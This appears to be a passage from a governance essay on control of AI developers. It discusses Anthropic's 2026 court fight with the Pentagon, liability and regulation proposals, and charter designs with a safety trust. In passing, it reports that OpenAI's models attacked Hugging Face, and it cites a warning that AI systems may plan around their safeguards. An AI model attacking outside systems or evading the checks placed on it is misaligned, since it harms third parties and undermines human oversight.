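The reply is a good argument against handing all of a founder's power to any single replacement. It is a weaker argument for secrecy or limits on lawsuits, since shareholders, employees and courts can check a controller without taking over. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share their strongest systems with several stakeholders, and governments to buy critical AI from several independent providers. Both proposals would reduce how much depends on any one controller.

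### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested how far a privately controlled developer can resist a government. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

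On February 24 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. He threatened either to designate it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

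Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". In March he designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

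| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defense procurement provision | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a system |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
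| Result | Anthropic won on nearly every claim | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the evidence for a security threat was thin. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. Its restrictions were only contract terms. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, one of his officials emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, though she did not require the Pentagon to buy anything.

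The appeals court in Washington considered the future versions of Claude that the Pentagon would need, which Anthropic would shape through training. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform work that the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but it held that the 2018 law doesn't require bad intent (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*).

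Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberate and deceptive sabotage. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined a brief on Anthropic's side, makes a similar criticism in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has overturned three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

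The government made refusal expensive for Anthropic but did not change its answer. The company told the San Francisco court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. Anthropic still listed on the stock market in November. A developer more dependent on government customers, such as SpaceX, which launches satellites for the Pentagon, might have given in.

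Anthropic's resistance is harder to credit to lock-in. The co-founders did not yet have their special share in February. Some investors had raised concerns, but there is no sign that they tried to overrule the company. A post on LexBlog compares Anthropic with OpenAI, which had a more elaborate system for protecting its mission but did not visibly resist the Pentagon. The post credits the conviction of Anthropic's leader more than the company's corporate form. This is only one comparison, but it fits Gadinis's point about discretion.

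Whether the refusal was itself unaccountable depends on how easily the Pentagon could switch suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others, and Anthropic offered to help move the Pentagon to one. A seller has no veto over a customer that can replace it. If only one developer had a capability the military needed, its founders' refusal would come much closer to the veto Hegseth complained about. The public might welcome the founders' restrictions on surveillance and still object that it had no way to change them.

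### Rules for every developer

Another view is that the law binding every developer matters more than who holds the votes at any one of them. Strine argues that companies with profitable new technologies need firm outside rules, though he doesn't compare voting structures. Without such rules, he says, sellers of products such as tobacco, asbestos and opioids paid shareholders large profits and never fully compensated their victims. He compares competition to a badly refereed soccer match, in which even the cleanest players start committing fouls to survive.

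Common rules would reduce the penalty for slowing down alone, which no share structure can do. They would also bind Musk and Zuckerberg, whom no mission guardian can overrule.

Strine's main tool is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its AI causes even if it took reasonable care. He would let companies use care as a defense later, once there are reliable ways to prove that a system is safe. Suppose a developer could save $200 million by skipping a test, but doing so would add a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. Its expected liability would be $500 million, so it should expect to lose money by skipping the test. A founder who owns 5% of the company would weigh a $10 million saving against an expected loss of $25 million and reach the same conclusion as a founder who owns 40%.

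Liability works much less well for the largest disasters. Suppose instead that skipping the test creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of $50 trillion of harm. The expected harm is still $500 million, but a developer worth $1 trillion can pay only $1 trillion. Its expected liability is therefore $10 million, so skipping the test now looks profitable.

Strine would make individual investors pay when a company can't. At Anthropic, that could mean making public shareholders pay for the decisions of people they cannot vote out. A rule for such a company would have to apply to the people who control it as well as its owners.

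Preventing the largest disasters therefore probably requires rules that apply before a release. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside developers and make the developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. It would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

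Regulation also depends on who controls the companies, because the companies lobby the people who write it. Strine wants political spending to require a plan approved by a large majority of shareholders. If the threshold were two-thirds, Musk could approve SpaceX's plan alone with his 84.4% of the votes. At Anthropic, the founder share would not be enough without about a third of the Class A votes.

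A regulator in the Commerce Department would answer to the president, who in 2026 was punishing a developer for keeping safety restrictions. A general law is still safer than the private bargain behind a golden share, because it applies to every company and Congress has to debate it in public. But a law that sets a minimum leaves the people in control of a developer to decide whether to do more. Anthropic chose to restrict access to Mythos Preview, and under most conceivable laws the next such decision will also belong to whoever controls the developer.

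## Which designs protect a mission and still let control end?

Any law Congress passes will probably leave many safety decisions to the people who control a developer, so founders still have to choose how to arrange that control. The comparison below tests six designs against the same five kinds of problems. In each case, the developer is assumed to be publicly listed, with founders who began with a sincere safety mission.

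- **Perpetual founder class:** the founders hold high-vote shares with no end date.
- **Founder class with a renewal vote:** the extra votes end after ten years unless the other shareholders extend them.
- **Founder class ending on events:** the extra votes end when the founders die, leave or sell most of their shares.
- **Trust electing most directors:** trustees with no financial stake choose a majority of the board, and investors can't remove them.
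- **Narrow golden share:** a private body can veto listed safety decisions, and ordinary shareholders elect the board.
- **Foundation ownership:** a non-profit foundation that chooses its own board holds most of the votes and much of the equity.

| Design | Investors want a safety policy dropped | Founders abandon the mission | Guardians overreach | A government applies pressure | Founders leave |
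|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual founder class | Founders can refuse | Nobody can stop them | No guardians | Founders decide whether to resist | They can keep control from outside |
| Renewal vote | Founders can refuse until the vote | Investors can end their control, but may not want to | No guardians | Founders decide, with less freedom near the vote | They keep control until the vote |
| Ending on events | Founders can refuse while they stay | Nobody can stop them | No guardians | Forcing the founders out ends their control | Investors take over |
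| Trust | The trust's directors can refuse | The directors can dismiss them | Nobody can remove the trustees | Trustees lose no money by resisting, but the company does | The trust keeps its majority |
| Narrow golden share | Holder can block a formal change, but not neglect | Holder can block listed decisions only | Holder can block and bargain, but not run the company | Holder can refuse consent, but not stop a new law | The veto continues |
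| Foundation | Foundation can refuse, at a cost to its own income | Foundation can replace them, unless they sit on its board | Only a court or public supervisor can step in | Its income and its supervisor are both pressure points | The foundation keeps control |

### Where the designs break

All six designs give someone a legal right to refuse investors, at least for a while. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, warns that formal rights are only part of control, because whoever provides the cash, computing power or know-how has influence too. In 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, but he returned within days under pressure from employees and investors. The holder of a golden share may also have no decision to veto if the safety team shrinks from 200 people to 50 because managers stop replacing those who leave.

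A renewal vote is weak protection against founders who abandon the mission, because the voters may have profited when the founders dropped expensive safety work. An event-based sunset doesn't help either, unless abandoning the mission is one of the events that trigger it.

A company without guardians can still suffer from overreach, because a founder with most of the votes can overreach as badly as any trustee, and nobody can dismiss the founder. Letting investors remove a trust's trustees would curb overreach but would also weaken honest trustees. The holder of a golden share can do less damage, but it can still refuse consent until the company gives it something outside the list of matters the share covers, as Britain's government did with BP over Britoil.

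Each design is vulnerable to government pressure in a different way. If control ends when a founder leaves, officials can change who runs the company by driving the founder out, and a trigger based on a felony conviction gives prosecutors the same power. Supervision by an attorney general can protect a foundation's mission, but it also lets an elected official interfere in the foundation's decisions, as Hershey's trustees found when they tried to sell the company.

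An event-based sunset ends the mission's legal protection when the founders leave, just as the company loses the people who believed in the mission most. The trust, the golden share and the foundation avoid this because none of them depends on the founders staying.

### Lock in decisions or people?

Founders who want a company to keep its principles can write a rule into its charter, give themselves extra votes, or create a board that picks its own members. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes these options from Hart and Zingales. The charter rule locks in a decision, while extra votes and a self-selecting board lock in people, who may later decide differently.

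A rule doesn't depend on anyone's character, but it becomes outdated. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scientific panel set up by the United Nations has warned that today's safeguards may fail once AI systems can understand them and plan around them. People can adapt to such changes, but they may lack the knowledge to do it well. Weiss distinguishes a conflict problem, where someone neglects safety because neglect pays, from a competence problem, where someone fails to see the danger. Choosing guardians with no money at stake helps only with the conflict problem.

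A drawback of the narrow golden share is that its holder has to know more than trustees who elect a board, despite having less power. Weiss expects outside guardians to do better when the job calls for judgment about policy more than about technology. Choosing a sensible director mostly takes policy judgment, while deciding whether a model could help someone build a weapon depends more on technical knowledge.

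The holder would therefore need technical help from people with access to the company's systems. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that evaluators can look and warn but can't stop anything. A golden share could give its holder the power to act on what the evaluators find.

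A charter can also lock in a procedure instead of a result. It can fix whom the company must notify, how long they have to object and on what grounds, and leave the tests in a schedule that changes every year. The company would need the guardians' consent only to weaken the schedule. To guard against neglect, the charter can set minimums that managers need permission to go below, such as 10% of the company's computing power for safety work.

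### Who votes on renewal?

Founders shouldn't vote on extending their own control, but excluding them is not enough because other shareholders may also have conflicts of interest. Employees with shares depend on the founders for their jobs. Weiss notes that large technology companies often invest in AI start-ups for reasons other than profit on the shares, such as early access to the technology or a market for their own products. A cloud company might vote to extend a founder's control as long as the start-up keeps buying its computing power.

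But excluding all these people would make the vote much cheaper for a hostile buyer to win. Suppose the founders own 10% of the equity, employees 15%, suppliers and business partners 30%, and everyone else 45%. If only that last group votes, holders of just over 22.5% of the company can decide the outcome, and a hedge fund with 5% of the company has about 11% of the votes. Capping the votes any one holder can cast would reduce the danger, and so would requiring voters to have held their shares for a year.

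If a single vote renews both the founders' power and the safety protections, investors who no longer want the founders in control have to end the protections too.

### Who receives control at expiry?

When special votes end, control normally passes to ordinary shareholders, but it can instead pass to a body that exists to protect the mission. Anthropic's charter combines the two. When the founder share lapses, investors would gain three board seats and the trust would keep four.

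If founders hand all their control to shareholders, the mission may be lost too. Handing it all to a trust protects the mission but leaves the trust in control. A third option is to let shareholders elect the board and give a body responsible for the mission a veto over a short list of decisions. This would end control while keeping some protection for the mission.

Founders might worry that investors will pay less for shares if shareholders never get control, but promising them control in the distant future probably raises the price only slightly. Suppose investors think real votes are worth 5% of a share's price and expect to get them in ten years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the promise adds about 1.9% to the price today. Founders who keep control permanently to protect a mission would therefore give up little, and a promised end date would be worth little to investors.

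### How hard should removal be?

At Anthropic, the majority that investors needed to override the trust was designed to rise over time. The company's advisers, whom Fried and Reiter quote, explained that experience would accumulate and that commitment would matter more as the technology grew more powerful. A sunset instead loosens protection as a company ages. But the evidence that protection loses value with age concerns founders, and may not apply to trustees who have no stake in the company.

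Fried and Reiter don't expect a large majority of investors to remove guardians who are protecting humanity from a real danger. Investors who wanted to remove them might still hold back for fear of public criticism or government intervention. This prediction is plausible when the danger is obvious, but less so when experts disagree about it.

The best design may let investors dismiss trustees but not choose their successors or cancel the role's powers. Investors could then remove a reckless trustee without escaping oversight. A delay before a dismissal takes effect would also help, because trustees who had blocked a release would stay in office while tempers cooled and evidence came in.

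### Who appoints the guardians?

Most mission guardians choose their own successors. Anthropic's founders helped pick the first trustees, and the law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Self-appointment keeps investors out of the selection, but it can produce a group of friends with the same blind spots.

How well guardians protect a mission also depends on the legal purpose they serve. Fried and Reiter observe that the Anthropic trust's purposes match the company's, including shareholders' financial interests. Trustees could therefore favor profit every time without obviously breaking their duty. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, has only its mission to consider.

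Someone also has to be able to sue guardians who do nothing. Anthropic's advisers said in 2023 that the company and groups of its long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* objects that shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but presumably not trustees who let it take profitable risks. The paper also doubts that one-year terms are suitable for trustees, since research suggests that foundation-owned companies do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners.

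*The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) suggests that employees, AI safety organizations or the government could each appoint some directors. This would make capture harder, because no single group could fill the board. But few people are qualified to serve. For example, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who was one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. His appointment gave the Foundation a second director with no vote on the company's board, as OpenAI had promised the states.

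### What outsiders need to see

A power that looks clear in a charter can depend on a contract that outsiders haven't read. Before Anthropic listed, its charter said that certain board decisions might need either the consent of a director elected by investors or the votes of 61% of the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's four of seven seats come to 57%, short of that threshold. Fried and Reiter could not tell how many decisions the rule covered, because the list was in a private agreement. The trust's majority could therefore have been enough to run the company or only enough to block decisions. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

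At minimum, a developer should publish every agreement that can change who wins a dispute. It should also say who decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's published framework gives that decision to the chief executive or a deputy, and a safety committee can intervene. Frazier saw nothing explicit in Anthropic's prospectus requiring managers to leave such a decision to the board.

Rosenbacke and colleagues set a higher standard, asking a developer to name the person who owns each consequential decision, give the date when the arrangement took effect, publish a number that others can check, and say whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop. They would keep objectors' names confidential so that junior employees could object safely. They think the most useful number is how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. A low count of blocked releases could mean that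 the guardians are weak or that managers fixed problems early.

They would also have developers publish how long a model takes to build and to check. A company that finishes a new version every ten days and needs 45 days to check each one will always have four or five unchecked versions, and will be tempted to use them internally. The weakness is that the company writes these records itself, so someone independent has to read them in full.

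### What scholars have proposed

Some proposals need no new law. Weiss argues that an ordinary Delaware corporation can do most of what the unusual structures do. Since 2024, Delaware has let a board sign a contract giving chosen shareholders power over its decisions, which could include a veto on safety matters. Other shareholders might claim that the directors breached their duty by signing, though Weiss thinks the claim would probably fail. A bigger drawback is that the parties can change the contract without anyone else's consent.

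The investment firm Variant argues in *AI Governance* that two protections still work when a mission becomes expensive to keep: a veto that the board can't quietly remove, and control by a body that doesn't profit from a sale. It finds that no AI developer has both. OpenAI's Foundation can veto a sale or a change of mission, but it owns about a quarter of the company and so would profit from a sale. Anthropic's trust owns none of the company, but when Fried and Reiter studied the charter, the trust had a right only to advance notice of a sale.

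Weiss's main objection to all such structures is that they can reduce both investment and founders' effort. Venture investors usually want a say over when a company is sold, and will pay less if guardians have that power. Founders may work less hard if someone can replace them on debatable safety grounds. Anthropic's record offering suggests that famous founders can ignore these drawbacks, but less famous start-ups can't, so a rule that forced every developer to adopt guardians might mostly burden the smaller ones. Weiss concludes that regulators should not treat these structures as a benchmark, and should look at who has real influence in each company.

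Others would change corporate law. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, would require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. That would be easy to write into a statute, but the committee would answer to whoever elects the directors, which at SpaceX is Elon Musk. OpenAI already had a safety committee when its models attacked Hugging Face. Carter (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, goes further, proposing a new kind of Delaware company called the "Artificial Intelligence Corporation". It would have one board for management and another for technical oversight, based on Germany's two-board system, with mandatory checkpoints during development. If Delaware alone adopted it, developers could incorporate elsewhere, as SpaceX has.

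McDonnell and Rozenshtein want regulators to reward developers with strong governance structures, perhaps with more freedom in designing their safety tests or preference for government contracts. At the extreme, only companies with a federal charter could develop advanced AI. They would also consider letting the government appoint one or a few directors or observers, which would give it information and a voice but not control. They compare this to proposals for a golden share in large banks.

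The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a strong objection to having a government director, who would have sat in the meetings where Anthropic decided how to answer the government's demands. Rewards could also go to companies for their paperwork, since Weiss notes that a start-up can advertise an unusual structure while the real power stays where it was. McDonnell and Rozenshtein concede that the greatest risk may be lulling regulators into doing less.

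Ball (2025) would leave companies' structures alone and rely on outside certification. Private bodies, licensed and supervised by the government, would certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. This would bring in technical expertise that governments often lack. But certifiers who compete for clients have a reason to be lenient, and the legal protection would weaken the incentive that Strine's liability proposal depends on.

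Rosenbacke and colleagues treat publication as a first step because one company can take it alone. The next step would be a contract giving an outsider the power to order a halt, followed by a law. Fried and Reiter's warning about rivals applies to the first two steps, since a developer without guardians can pursue whatever a developer with them gives up.

### A worked charter

The invented charter below combines several of these ideas. It has separate provisions for the founders' control and the safety veto, so that one can end without the other.

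> 1. The founders' shares carry ten votes each for ten years after listing, then one vote each. A founder who stops working for the company loses the extra votes at once.
> 2. Unconnected shareholders may extend the ten years by five at a time, by a majority of the votes cast in a separate vote on that question. Founders, directors, employees and major business partners may not vote, and no holder may cast more than 5% of the votes.
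> 3. A safety trust holds one share with no economic value. The company must notify the trust before it releases or internally uses a model above a set capability level, weakens its safety policy or tests, gives safety work less than 10% of its computing power, or sells itself or its most capable models.
> 4. The trust may object within 30 days, with written reasons, if it finds a serious risk to people outside the company. Arbitrators hear any appeal within another 30 days. If the trust doesn't object, the company may go ahead.
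> 5. Employees, unconnected shareholders and three scientific bodies each appoint one trustee for a single six-year term.
> 6. An outside reviewer with permanent access to the company's systems advises the trust. Each year the reviewer publishes how many decisions the trust examined, how many changed and how many the trust blocked. The company pays five years of the reviewer's budget in advance.
> 7. Two-thirds of unconnected shareholders' votes can dismiss the trustees, and the dismissal takes effect after six months. The bodies in article 5 choose the replacements.
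> 8. Changes to articles 2 to 8 need the consent of the trust and of two-thirds of unconnected shareholders' votes.

If investors demanded that the company drop its safety policy, the trust could refuse, and the 10% rule would make it harder to quietly cut the safety team's resources. After ten years investors might control the board, but the new directors would still have to notify the trust. The exact date of the sunset therefore matters less, because a sunset during a dangerous period would change who ran the company but leave the trust's veto in place.

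Founders who abandoned the mission would face the same veto, and they couldn't repeal it with their own votes. They could still run the company badly in ways not on the list. If the staff agreed with them, they could all leave together and start again at a rival, because article 3 covers the company's models but not its people.

Trustees who overreached would have to give reasons within a deadline, persuade the arbitrators and risk dismissal. Investors could dismiss one set of trustees after another, but each attempt would take six months and leave the veto in place. The 30-day limit might be too short to examine a difficult model, or too long if the company were producing a new one every week. If the founders left, their extra votes would end and the trust would continue.

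The charter fails when a government wants a safeguard removed. It binds only the company and its shareholders, so a valid law ordering the company to supply a model without restrictions would override the trust's objection. The government may not even need a law. Suppose defense officials want the company to delete a limit on surveillance from its safety policy, and the trust refuses. The officials cancel the company's contracts and tell other contractors to stop using its models. An appeals court has accepted that a developer's influence over its future models can justify treating the developer as a supply risk, and a written veto held by private trustees would make that argument easier to make. The company's revenue falls. Its shareholders, many of whom have no strong views on surveillance, use article 7 to dismiss the trustees, and the new trustees know their predecessors were dismissed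 for refusing the government's request.
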